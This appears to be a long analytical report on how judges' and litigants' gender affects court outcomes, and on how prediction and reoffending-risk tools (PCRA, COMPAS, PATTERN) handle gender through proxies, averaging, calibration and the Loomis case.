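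Later writers have sometimes applied the finding too broadly. Ash and colleagues cite it as evidence that the judge's gender matters in sexual harassment cases, one of the areas where Boyd and colleagues found no difference.

Other differences among judges can also matter more than their gender. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash et al., 2024) measured how strongly judges' written opinions associate men and women with stereotyped roles, again relying on near-random assignment. Judges who used more stereotyped language voted more conservatively in gender-related cases. They were also more likely to reverse a lower-court decision if a woman had made it. The trial judge's gender might therefore help a model predict reversals, but partly because of the attitudes of the judges hearing the appeal.

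### Settlement and speed in American trial courts

Trial judges show a similar pattern in sex discrimination suits. Knepper (2018), in *When the Shadow Is the Substance*, found that women who sued for sex discrimination at work were substantially more likely to settle and to win compensation when the judge was a woman. The civil cases were randomly assigned to federal trial judges, so differences between the suits are unlikely to explain the result.

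Reports disagree about how much more often sex discrimination suits settle under female judges. Pospis Law's *Sex Discrimination Cases Are More Likely to Settle Under Female Judges* (2018) puts the increase at 6.7 percentage points, whereas Courthouse News puts it at 6.7 percent. If 60% of suits settled before male judges, the first figure would mean 66.7% before female judges and the second 64%. Pospis Law also relays a possible explanation, that female judges are better at recognising less blatant discrimination. If so, the difference would come mostly from borderline suits, and including the judge's gender would do little to improve a model's predictions where the evidence is overwhelming.

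LSE's *Diverse Federal trial judges are more likely to rule in favor of minorities and women* describes research with similar findings for trial judges. Women judges sided more often than men with people who alleged sex discrimination at work. Black judges were more likely than white judges to side with plaintiffs who alleged race or sex discrimination. A model that includes judges' gender but not their race would not capture the second difference, or part of it would appear as an effect of gender if race and gender are correlated among the judges.

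Cases before women judges in American trial courts also appear to settle more often and sooner. The evidence comes from nearly 18,000 civil rights and tort cases (claims for injury or other civil wrongs) that ended in four federal trial courts over nine years. One proposed reason is that women judges manage cases more collaboratively, but the data don't record how judges behaved in meetings with the parties.

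This need not conflict with the Indian finding that male judges are quicker. Settlement is hardly available in Indian criminal courts, where plea bargaining disposes of fewer than 0.5% of pending cases, so a judge who is good at bringing two sides to an agreement has little chance to save time that way. The two studies also measure speed differently, one by the time to a settlement and the other by whether the court reached a decision within six months. A developer predicting delay in Indian civil courts could not safely assume that the direction of the effect in either study applies there.

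### Asylum decisions

The largest raw gap between women and men judges comes from American immigration courts, which belong to the executive branch of government. Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (2019) presents figures from *Refugee Roulette*, a study of disparities in asylum decisions. Women granted asylum in 54% of cases and men in 37%. Previous careers don't account for the difference, because women granted more often than men with similar experience:

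| Judge's previous work | Women's grant rate | Men's grant rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 49.8% | 33.9% | 15.9 |
| Immigration service or Homeland Security | 46.1% | 35.5% | 10.6 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 64.0% | 43.2% | 20.8 |

The gap between male and female judges was still there a decade later. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, analysed decisions by 293 immigration judges from 2015 to 2017 and found that male judges had denied 66% of asylum cases and female judges 50%.

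Some of this gap could reflect where women judges work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2017) examined 595,795 applications at 28 of the 58 immigration courts. Judges in New York granted more than half, while judges in Atlanta and Omaha granted fewer than 5%. If women judges sat more often in New York, location would explain part of the gap.

TRAC, a data research centre at Syracuse University, also warns against comparing judges in different cities, because applicants from one country often settle near each other and the strength of claims varies. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* argues that judges in the same court can be compared if cases are allocated at random and each judge hears enough of them. Every judge then receives an equivalent mix of cases, so differences in grant rates must have another cause.

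Adjustment reduces the gender gap but doesn't remove it. The usual measure is the odds ratio, where odds are the chance of a grant divided by the chance of a denial. The raw grant rates of 54% for women judges and 37% for men give a ratio of 2.0. After adjustment for applicants and for judges' other characteristics, the ratio in the *Refugee Roulette* research fell to 1.61, and later estimates for American asylum decisions are lower, at 1.43 and 1.14. If men granted 37% of cases, women would grant about 49%, 46% and 40% at those ratios. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) reports that the official analysis also found women judges more likely to grant asylum when the court and the type of case were held constant.

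Raman and colleagues measured how often judges agree with one another. Using nearly 6 million immigration proceedings, they compared each decision with those that other judges at the same court made for applicants of the same nationality in the same five-year period. A judge's consistency score is the average share of those decisions that match the judge's own. Female judges averaged 0.767 and male judges 0.804.

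It would be wrong to conclude that women decide more erratically. Only about 13% of all the proceedings ended in a grant. In a court with that rate, a denial agrees with 87% of other decisions and a grant with only 13%. A judge who grants a share g of her cases, without regard to how her colleagues treat similar ones, can therefore expect a score of

0.13g + 0.87(1 − g) = 0.87 − 0.74g.

If she grants 10% of her cases, she scores about 0.80, and if she grants 15%, about 0.76. That five-point rise in her grant rate changes her score by as much as the difference between women and men. The researchers found that scores fell steeply as grant rates rose. In courts where nearly every judge grants asylum, the same generous judge would look highly consistent.

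The study also shows that an accurate prediction can easily be mistaken for an explanation. A model that used the consistency score and a similar score for political influence classified 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 87% for always predicting denial. Raman and colleagues took this as evidence that the judge and the political climate explain most of the variation in outcomes, but they had calculated both scores from the decisions the model was meant to predict, a leak that they acknowledge.

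### Women and men as defendants

American federal courts give men longer prison sentences on average than women. Even when judges are assigned at random, female and male defendants can differ in their crimes, criminal records and family circumstances. The average also covers only people who were charged and convicted, so unequal treatment at earlier stages may not show up in it, or may look like leniency at sentencing.

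The same limit applies to the Indian acquittal gap. Ash and colleagues could test whether women judges treated women defendants better than male judges did, but not whether all judges treated women better or worse than they deserved. If every judge were equally biased for or against women, the in-group estimate would still be zero.

*Cornell study finds gendered language gaps in capital trials* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) describes how a Cornell University team looked for different treatment in the language of trials. The team compared the records of 48 defendants tried as women with those of 89 men. The records averaged 450,000 words each. The researchers divided them into 500-word blocks, counted terms by theme and compared cases with similar crimes, victims and motives. They also compared defendants matched by race, parenthood and relationship to the victim. Terms about gender roles, sexuality,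 appearance and LGBTQ+ identity were consistently more common in the women's trials, while terms about drugs, immigration, violence and racial tropes were more common in the men's.

All 137 trials ended in a death sentence, so the study can't show whether such language makes that sentence more likely. That would require records of trials in which women faced a possible death sentence but didn't receive one. If prosecutors spoke about women's sexuality just as often in those trials, the language would indicate that a defendant was a woman but wouldn't help predict her sentence. A reference to an affair may also be evidence of motive rather than a sign of prejudice, and a word count can't separate the two, so the researchers read passages closely.

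There is better evidence that prosecutors use such material against women. Greenfield and Babcock (2026), in *Sex on Trial*, reviewed the trial transcripts of every woman on death row in the United States. They started from the case of Brenda Andrew, whose prosecutors presented her sexual relationships, clothing and underwear as proof of guilt, and found that these tactics were far from unique. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court recognised that such sexualising evidence may violate a defendant's right to a fair process.

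*Women who kill their partners are often judged* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 24 studies in which the media, jurors and judges often viewed these women through rigid stereotypes of how a woman should behave. The studies cover a narrow group of defendants, and evidence that stereotypes exist doesn't show how much a model should adjust the chance of conviction. It does suggest that a single weight for "female defendant" could be wrong for many women, if courts are lenient towards those who fit their expectations and harsh towards those who don't.

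### Women and men as advocates

An advocate's gender could affect how judges listen, and oral argument offers a way to observe this. *Heard or Halted?* (Tong, 2025) tests whether interruptions change what advocates say and whether justices use more negative language when they interrupt women. It uses 12,663 passages of speech from exchanges between advocates and justices at the US Supreme Court from 2010 to 2019. To answer the first question, Tong converted the speech before and after each interruption into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The lists were very similar, so interruptions did not substantially change the content of the arguments.

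That analysis does not cover case outcomes. An advocate who keeps to her argument after an interruption may still lose, and a justice who interrupts often may be testing a position he intends to support. Interruptions would also be of limited use to a forecaster because they happen only at the hearing, long after most litigants have had to decide whether to sue or settle.

Comparing how often female and male advocates win is also difficult because clients choose their lawyers. Suppose that advocates for the government win 70% of their cases and private advocates win 50%, whatever their gender. If half of the women but only a quarter of the men work for the government, women will win 60% of their cases and men 55%. The advocate's gender would then improve the predictions of a model that had no column for the type of client, but a private client who hired a woman because of that forecast would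 still have a 50% chance of winning. Courts or legal aid offices that assign defence lawyers by rota could provide a fairer test, because women and men would receive similar clients and a difference in results would be more likely to come from the advocates themselves or from how courts respond to them.

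## How a past difference becomes a prediction, and what removing gender changes

If a court prediction model has no gender column, a woman and a man whose other details match will get the same forecast. Past unequal treatment can still affect that forecast, because training assigns part of its effect to features that differ between women's and men's cases. Developers can correct for this in several ways, but each leaves its own errors.

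### One court, with and without unequal treatment

In an invented example, women have brought 1,000 cases in a court and men another 1,000. Half of the women's cases and a fifth of the men's are family cases. Among family cases, 60% run late, compared with 30% of all others. Within each type, women's and men's cases run late at the same rate.

Women's cases still run late more often overall. Women have 300 late family cases and 150 late cases of other types, which together make up 45% of their total. Men have 120 and 240, or 36% of their total. A model with gender as its only feature would predict a risk of delay 9 percentage points higher for women than for men. Once the developer adds case type, the weight on gender falls to zero.

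Now suppose the court also treats women worse, which adds 10 percentage points to their risk of delay in both types of case. Women's family cases then run late 70% of the time and their other cases 40%, or 55% overall. Men stay at 36%. Of the 19-point gap, 9 points come from the mix of cases and 10 from the penalty. In real records, a difference like this penalty could come from any of the sources discussed in the previous section, and a model would learn it the same way whatever the source.

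A model with both case type and gender can reproduce these rates exactly. It starts from a risk of 30%, then adds 30 percentage points for a family case and 10 for a woman. The penalty is visible as the weight on gender.

### Dropping the gender column

Without gender, the model can give only one prediction for each type of case. Of the 700 family cases, 470 ran late (350 women's and 120 men's), so it predicts 67.1%. Of the 1,300 other cases, 440 ran late, so it predicts 33.8%. Because women have more family cases, their average prediction is 50.5%, against 40.5% for men.

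The difference between the two types has grown from 30 points to 33.3, although a family case adds exactly 30 points for women and for men. The extra 3.3 points are part of the penalty. Women brought 71.4% of the family cases but only 38.5% of the others, so the case-type column partly stands in for gender:

weight without gender = weight with gender + penalty × difference in women's share

33.3 = 30 + 10 × (0.714 − 0.385)

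*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) calls the added term a proxy effect. It follows from a standard statistical formula and doesn't depend on whether gender causes the delays. A proxy effect arises whenever the missing attribute helps predict the outcome and correlates with a remaining feature.

The average predictions for women and men differ by 10 points, but the mix of cases accounts for about 9 of those, so only about 1 point of the 10-point penalty remains in the gap. The rest of the penalty becomes prediction error. The model underpredicts women's risk of delay by 4.5 points on average and overpredicts men's by the same amount. A woman with a contract claim gets a forecast of 34% when her real risk is 40%, and a man with a family case gets 67% when his is 60%. If the woman plans her finances around the forecast, she is more likely than she thinks to run out of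 money before the case ends.

The better the remaining features identify gender, the more of the penalty stays in the gap. In a linear model with a uniform penalty, the share that stays equals R², the proportion of the variation in gender that the other features explain. Case type explains about 10% of that variation here. In the Spanish custody appeals that Muñoz Soro and Serrano-Cinca studied, the type of custody requested explains about 46% of the variation in the plaintiff's sex, so 4.6 points of a 10-point penalty would stay. For a model that uses the full text of a case, including every "she" and "wife", the share could approach 100%, and deleting a separate gender column would then change almost nothing.

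Dropping the column also makes the unequal treatment harder to find. Someone who inspects the model will see a large weight on family cases and none on gender, and may reasonably conclude that family cases are slow. If the developer also deletes gender from the stored records, nobody can compare women's predicted delays with their actual ones and find the 4.5-point error. One remedy that Prince and Schwarcz propose in the *Iowa Law Review* is a duty to collect and disclose data on people's membership of protected groups.

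### Dropping the proxies too

A developer who also wants to remove the proxy effect can delete case type. In the example that leaves no features, so the model predicts the overall rate of 45.5% for everyone. The gap between predictions for women and men disappears, but the model underpredicts women's delays by 9.5 points. It also can't distinguish family cases from quicker ones, although family cases are slower for both women and men.

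A real court's data has more columns, but few are likely to be completely unrelated to gender. Yang and Dobbie found that every feature they tested in New York's bail records correlated with the defendant's race, so a strict ban on proxies for race would have left no features to predict with.

Deleting only the strongest proxies requires a rule for identifying them. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a proxy "far from obvious". Past choices have been inconsistent. Yang and Dobbie recount that the US Parole Commission removed employment and education from its reoffending score because they correlated too closely with race. It kept prior convictions, which also correlate with race in the New York data.

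Some proposals rely on measurement instead of judgement. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson define proxies partly by how closely a component of the model correlates with the protected attribute, and give algorithms for finding them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could limit a variable's proxy power instead of banning the variable.

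A cap on how well any single variable predicts gender would not limit how well several variables predict it together. Suppose that one column predicts a person's gender correctly 65% of the time, for women and men alike. A majority vote of nine such columns would be correct 83% of the time if their errors are independent. Each column might pass the test even though a model using all nine could identify most people's gender. Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination to become a greater problem as models improve and datasets grow.

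### Fitting with gender, then averaging it out

Another approach separates training from prediction to keep the proxies but remove the part of their weight that comes from gender. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes it as a way to eliminate proxy effects while losing less accuracy than a ban on contentious variables would.

The developer first trains the model with gender included. In the example, this gives the original weights of 30 points for a family case and 10 for a woman. Because gender has its own weight, case type doesn't act as a proxy for it, and the weight for case type doesn't rise to 33.3.

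To make predictions, the developer then enters the proportion of women in the data as everyone's gender value. That proportion is 0.5 here, so every case gets half of the 10-point penalty. The predictions are 65% for family cases and 35% for others, regardless of who brings them. The average prediction is 50% for women and 41% for men, and the remaining 9-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases.

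Yang and Dobbie describe an alternative in which the developer trains the model on one group and applies it to everyone. A model trained on men's cases predicts a 60% chance of running late for family cases and 30% for others. These figures estimate how often women's cases would run late if the court treated women as it treats men. The predictions for women average 45%, while their actual rate is 55%. The difference is the 10-point penalty, so the method is a good way to measure unequal treatment, but its forecasts for women are 10 points too low.

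| Model | Family cases | Other cases | Women's average | Men's average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender included (matches true rates) | 70% women, 60% men | 40% women, 30% men | 55% | 36% | 19 |
| Gender dropped | 67.1% | 33.8% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 10 |
| Gender and case type dropped | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0 |
| Gender fitted, then averaged out | 65% | 35% | 50% | 41% | 9 |
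| Trained on men only | 60% | 30% | 45% | 36% | 9 |

The methods that ignore gender at the prediction stage all give women inaccurate forecasts, because the court in the example treats women differently. Averaging produces an error of 5 points for women, compared with 4.5 for dropping the column. The best model depends on whether the user wants to know what the court will do or what it would do without the penalty.

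Averaging keeps the penalty out of the gap between women's and men's average predictions only when the penalty is the same in every type of case. Suppose the court penalises women in family cases but not in others, and the model has learned this. Its averaged predictions are 65% for family cases and 30% for others. Every family prediction now includes half of the penalty, and because women have more family cases, the gap is 10.5 points, 1.5 more than the mix of cases explains. A model trained only on men's cases would still give a gap of 9 points. Differences between men and women that depend on the type of case do occur, as in the Spanish custody appeals.

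Both methods also need reliable gender data for training. Random errors in the labels, such as from guessing gender by name, shrink the estimated weight on gender. The weight on case type then again includes the rest of the penalty.

Neither method tests whether the 9-point gap reflects unequal treatment. If a court gave its family list too few judges because women bring most of those cases, the resulting delay would be unequal treatment, but the calculation would still count it as an ordinary difference between types of case.

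### What happened with race in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested these methods on bail records from New York City. They studied race, and their sample contains only men, so the results can't show how well the methods work for gender. They also predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, not what the court will decide.

The sample was 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges had released Black or white men before trial. The features included age, current charges, past convictions, past missed hearings and the average income of the county of arrest. These features resemble those in the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score that leaves out race and gender.

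When Yang and Dobbie's model included race, the predicted risk of missing a hearing was 3.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same other features. When they removed race, the other weights shifted as the formula predicts. For example, the reduction in predicted risk for a drink-driving charge grew from 6.4 points to 7.2, because 12% of white defendants but only 4% of Black defendants faced such a charge.

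They then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the whole sample.

| Model | Black share of those released | Missed a hearing after release |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race dropped | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race fitted, then averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Dropping the race column raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging raised it by another 0.9, so most of the change came from dropping the column. Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effects substantial. They estimate that the extra 0.9 points would have meant releasing about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city over the five years, with 76 more missed hearings. At a release rate of 70%, training only on white defendants gave a slightly lower Black share than dropping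 race did.

The worked example shows a similar pattern. Removing the gender column eliminates 9 of the 10 penalty points in the gap, and the developer's averaging eliminates the last one. Neither result would carry over to a model with much stronger proxies for gender, such as the type of custody requested.

The loss of accuracy in New York was small, but the model had little accuracy to lose, since it explained less than 5% of the variation in missed hearings even with race included. A court prediction model that relied more on gender and its proxies could lose much more accuracy if they were removed.

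Yang and Dobbie explain how to extend the method to gender, but they did not test this extension. A developer would include both race and gender when training the model, then enter the average value of each for every defendant when making predictions.

### Hiding an attribute in the text of a case

Averaging requires a gender column with its own weight. A model that takes the text of case files as input has no such column, and deleting words like "she" and "wife" would leave many other clues to gender.

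The wording of a judgment can also reflect the court's view of a party. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out that prediction models usually take the facts of a criminal case from the written judgment, where the account often leans towards guilt. If judges had described women's evidence more sceptically than men's, a model could learn from the sceptical wording even with every gendered word removed.

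Adversarial training tries to remove an attribute from the numbers that represent a text. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the list to predict the outcome. A second component, the adversary, uses the same list to guess the attribute. Training makes the adversary as good at guessing as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder to minimise

error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in guessing the attribute.

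The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary guesses badly. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much hiding the attribute matters compared with predicting the outcome.

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, applied this method to about 11,000 statements of facts from the court's judgments. They tried to stop the model from relying on which state the applicant had complained about, the length of the text, and words that helped the model but had no legal relevance. They didn't try to remove gender.

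To find such words, they trained small decision trees to predict the outcome, removed the words the trees had used and repeated the process. An expert on the court sorted these words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. One irrelevant word was "represented", which appeared in a standard opening sentence in cases the court had rejected on procedural grounds. The dataset counted those cases as "no violation". When the researchers inserted the word into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, the prediction flipped.

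Paragraph numbers, which start lower in rejected cases, were an even stronger shortcut. The original model's F1 score on the main violation task was 81%, but the same model scored 51% when tested on texts without the numbers. A high score can depend heavily on features that no lawyer would consider relevant.

Santosh and colleagues judged the adversarial models by whether they relied on the same paragraphs an expert had marked as important. On the test cases, the overlap was 3 to 4 points higher than for a model whose only change was the removal of paragraph numbers, but it stayed below 50% on every task. Predictive performance changed by less than 2 points on the main measures. This is modest evidence that the method can change which paragraphs a model relies on with little effect on its performance. These results don't show how much information about the unwanted attributes remained.

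A developer could use the same set-up with an adversary that guesses gender. But in the worked example, guessing "woman" for family cases and "man" for the rest is right 65% of the time. To bring the adversary down to 50%, the encoder would have to discard case type as well, and the model would again predict 45.5% for everyone. A low λ gives results close to dropping the gender column and a high λ gives results close to dropping every proxy, so choosing λ still requires a judgement about which differences a forecast may use.

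El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, 2026) tested another technique on judgments of the same court and included gender. They trained LegalBERT, a language model specialised in legal English, to identify the relevant articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. During training, they pushed apart the model's internal representations of opposites that express warmth or competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes.

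The technique did not reduce the gender gap in how often the model predicted an article. Averaged over seven articles, the gap was 14.9 points before the change and 15.6 after, a difference within the variation between training runs. Using pairs such as "he" and "she" instead of the stereotype words didn't reduce the gap either.

This is weak evidence about gender. El Kacemi and colleagues had no record of applicants' gender and formed their groups by searching for 40 keywords, so they compared texts with and without those words rather than women and men. The groups were also very uneven, with 931 of the 1,000 test documents in one and 69 in the other. In addition, the technique pushes the words in each pair further apart. For "he" and "she", this could make gender easier to detect, whereas adversarial training is meant to make it harder.

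Their more useful finding is that the words an explanation tool ranked as most important became a worse guide to the model's predictions, while the gap between the groups hardly changed. A developer who sees that a correction has changed a model's explanations therefore can't assume that it has changed the gap. El Kacemi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Brandl and colleagues compared five fairness methods on this court's cases and on a set of biographies, and found that the methods did not consistently make models fairer.

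### From forecast to settlement and back into the data

A forecast can influence the cases that later models learn from. In the first section's example, the model gave Elena Marsh a 52.5% chance of winning her claim against a building company, or 47.5% if it scored women lower. If the claim is worth $100,000, the lower forecast reduces its expected value from $52,500 to $47,500.

Suppose each side would spend $10,000 on a trial and both trust the model. With the higher forecast, Marsh should accept any offer above $42,500 and the company should pay up to $62,500, so they might settle halfway, at $52,500. With the lower forecast, the range is $37,500 to $57,500 and the halfway point is $47,500. Marsh gets $5,000 less, even though no judge has treated her differently. Because the case settles, there is no court decision that could show the forecast was too low.

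If an insurer trains its next model on the amounts it has paid, the model will predict lower payments for claims like Marsh's when a woman brings them. Dropping the gender column at that stage would again only partly help, because the model would link some of the reduction to other features that distinguish women's claims.

Feedback of this kind can preserve a difference without increasing it. Suppose the court has stopped treating women worse, 60% of claims settle in line with the forecast, and the rest go to judgment, where women and men now receive the same amounts on average. The old model's $5,000 gap becomes a $3,000 gap in the new data. A model trained on those data predicts a $3,000 gap, which becomes $1,800 in the next round. The effect of the old treatment fades, but it still influences payments for several generations of models after the court has changed. If every claim settled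 in line with the forecast, the gap would stay at $5,000 indefinitely.

The effect can also be the opposite. If lawyers refused any claim with less than a 50% chance of success, Marsh would find no lawyer, but a man with the same contract would find one. The women who still reached court would have stronger claims than the men and would win more often, so the next model might raise its forecasts for women. Its training data would not include the women whom lawyers had turned away.

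Forecasts of delay can influence the outcome they predict more directly. If a court office gives later hearing dates to cases with a high predicted risk of delay, many of those predictions will come true. If it gives those cases early attention instead, the predictions will look too pessimistic. Either policy will affect women more than men if women have more of the cases predicted to be slow.

Measuring such feedback requires records from before and after lawyers or courts started using a model, and preferably a comparison with similar cases for which nobody saw a forecast. Yang and Dobbie, Santosh and colleagues, and El Kacemi and colleagues all used fixed sets of past cases, so we can't tell from their results whether the feedback occurs or how strong it is.

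Yang and Dobbie do discuss a related problem, in which judges' decisions, not a model's, shape the data. They could observe missed hearings only among defendants whom judges had released. If judges detained the women or men they considered most likely to miss a hearing, the released defendants would not be representative of those detained. A model that predicts the bail decision itself avoids this gap, because the court records a decision for both groups. A model of civil judgments has a similar gap for settled claims.

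## Why some reoffending scores keep gender as an input

Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a reoffending score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk and lead officials to treat them too harshly. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use this example to argue that a fair risk score sometimes has to account for a protected attribute. Their argument depends on a property called calibration.

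### What calibration requires

A score is calibrated if its predictions agree with what happens. Of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of rearrest, about 30% should have a new arrest. Calibration between women and men requires the same agreement within each group:

P(rearrest | score, gender) = P(rearrest | score).

In words, anyone who already knows a person's score learns nothing more about the chance of rearrest from the person's gender.

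A poorly calibrated tool can still rank people well. Adding 15 percentage points to every woman's estimated risk, for example, doesn't change the women's order. Most published tests of risk tools measure ranking. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, found that very few validation studies report calibration. A tool with a good published record may therefore overstate women's risk without anyone having checked.

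### A federal tool without gender

American federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. Its developers left gender out, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018). In a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders, Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested the effect of this omission. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* gives extracts from their study.

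The PCRA ranked both women and men well by risk of reoffending, but men reoffended more often than women with the same score. Among people at "moderate" risk, 37% of women and 52% of men reoffended. Across the scale, men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to have a new arrest for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to have one for a violent crime.

The error is larger for women because there are fewer of them. If women made up 15% of the moderate group, the overall rate would be about 50%. A forecast of 50% for everyone would overstate women's risk by 13 percentage points and understate men's by 2.

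Women also had slightly lower scores than men on average, entirely because they had shorter criminal records. The tool therefore reflected part of the difference in reoffending between women and men without using gender as an input, but criminal records didn't account for all of it.

Skeem and colleagues expected to find little gender bias, and one of them worked for the office that runs the PCRA, so their finding that it overstates women's risk is unlikely to reflect a wish to discredit the tool. They propose keeping the scores but interpreting them differently for women and men. They warn that few other tools have been tested this way, and that it is unclear whether tools that include gender overstate women's risk any less.

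Research on young people suggests the same. *Comparing meters to yards* uses data on 241,596 young people in ten states to compare ways of building a risk tool. It describes females as often placed in a higher risk category than their risk justifies.

### COMPAS scores in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that scores people from one to ten. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. Using these data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women reoffended less often than men with the same score.

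The data contain an error that affects the rates but not this comparison. ProPublica meant to follow everyone for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it correctly dropped people it had followed for less time if they had not reoffended, but wrongly kept 998 who had. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

The correction removes 13% of the women (from 1,395 to 1,213) and 14% of the men (from 5,819 to 5,003). Because these shares are nearly equal, the pattern by sex remains. When Barenstein redrew the comparison with the corrected data, the rates were lower but the relative pattern was similar.

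### Separate scales, scored items and omission

PATTERN, the risk assessment tool that American federal prisons use, has separate scales for women and men. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested it on 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left prison in the 2019 fiscal year. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that risk assessment instruments do not use gender as a predictor, which is true of the PCRA and of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score mentioned in the previous section, but not of PATTERN.

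PATTERN scores men and women on separate scales, with one pair for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Each scale has its own points for items such as age and criminal history, and its own boundaries between risk levels. For example, a man reaches "high" risk of any reoffending at 55 points and a woman at 53. Prisoners at minimum or low risk on both scales for their gender can earn extra time off for completing programmes.

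The table shows the share of people at each level who reoffended within three years. "Any reoffending" means a new arrest (excluding most traffic offences) or a return to federal custody.

| Risk level | Men, any reoffending | Women, any reoffending | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
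| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

For any reoffending, women and men at the same risk level reoffended at similar rates, except at the highest level. The gap at low and medium risk was 2 to 3 percentage points, although men's overall rate was 15 points higher than women's. The rates matched less closely on the violent reoffending scales, where high-risk women reoffended about as often as medium-risk men. There were only about 57 high-risk women, but chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between them and high-risk men.

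Separate scales for men and women don't guarantee calibration, which also depends on where the developers set the boundaries. They also don't correct errors within each gender. PATTERN's general scales overstate the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian women relative to white women, and the same is true among men. Similarly, the PCRA counts age as a risk factor but still overstates the risk of older people.

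A simpler design makes gender a scored item on a single scale, for instance by adding points for being male. A man then always scores higher than a woman whose other answers are identical. This can correct an average gap between men and women, but it assumes the gap in points is the same for everyone. Separate scales also allow an item such as a past escape to count for more for one gender than for the other.

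Another design uses the same questions and points for everyone but ranks women against women and men against men. This is called norming, and it can further overstate women's risk. Suppose 30 points is higher than 65% of men's totals and 85% of women's. On a ten-point scale, a man with 30 points would score 7 and a woman with 30 points would score 9. If women with 30 points reoffend less often than men with 30 points, the woman gets a higher score despite her lower risk.

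### *State v. Loomis*

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the two sides disagreed about which of these designs COMPAS used. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five on supervision.

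Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because a court may not sentence a person on the basis of gender. He believed that the tool treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS gave women and men the same assessment and then compared each person with a group of the same gender. Loomis objected to both uses of gender. Neither side could prove its account, because the company kept the method secret.

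The court rejected the objection. It held that gender made the scores more accurate, which benefited defendants as well as the justice system, and that a tool ignoring gender would misclassify both women and men. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because evidence that gender-blind tools overstate women's risk does not show that COMPAS's use of gender corrected the problem. If the state's description was right, norming scores by gender could have widened the error. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population, so the court had no local figures to check this.

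The second reason holds only if the scores did not affect the sentence. If a man's gender raised his score, and a judge gave him a longer sentence because of that score, his gender would have affected the sentence even if the judge never thought about it.

The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how long or severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live in the community. A judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

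Any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must caution in writing that the tool's method is secret, that it may overstate risk for minority offenders, that it has not been studied in Wisconsin, and that it describes groups, not individuals. The report must also note the tool's original purpose. None of these cautions mentions gender, so a judge who reads them would not learn that the same score may mean a different risk for a woman than for a man.

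### The equal protection objection

Loomis did not argue that COMPAS violated the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, so the court did not decide that question. The clause limits how governments may classify people, and the leading case on gender is *Craig v. Boren* (1976). An Oklahoma law let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, and the state defended it with statistics on young men and drinking. The US Supreme Court struck the law down. It held that a classification by gender must be substantially related to achieving an important government objective, and that statistics about the average man were too weak a basis for one.

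The legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom the Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes, pointed out in 2014 that a tool using gender will always give men higher scores than otherwise identical women. A man would then face a stricter decision because of what other men have done. Many people also differ from the average for their gender. In the PCRA figures, 48% of moderate-risk men did not reoffend, and 37% of moderate-risk women did.

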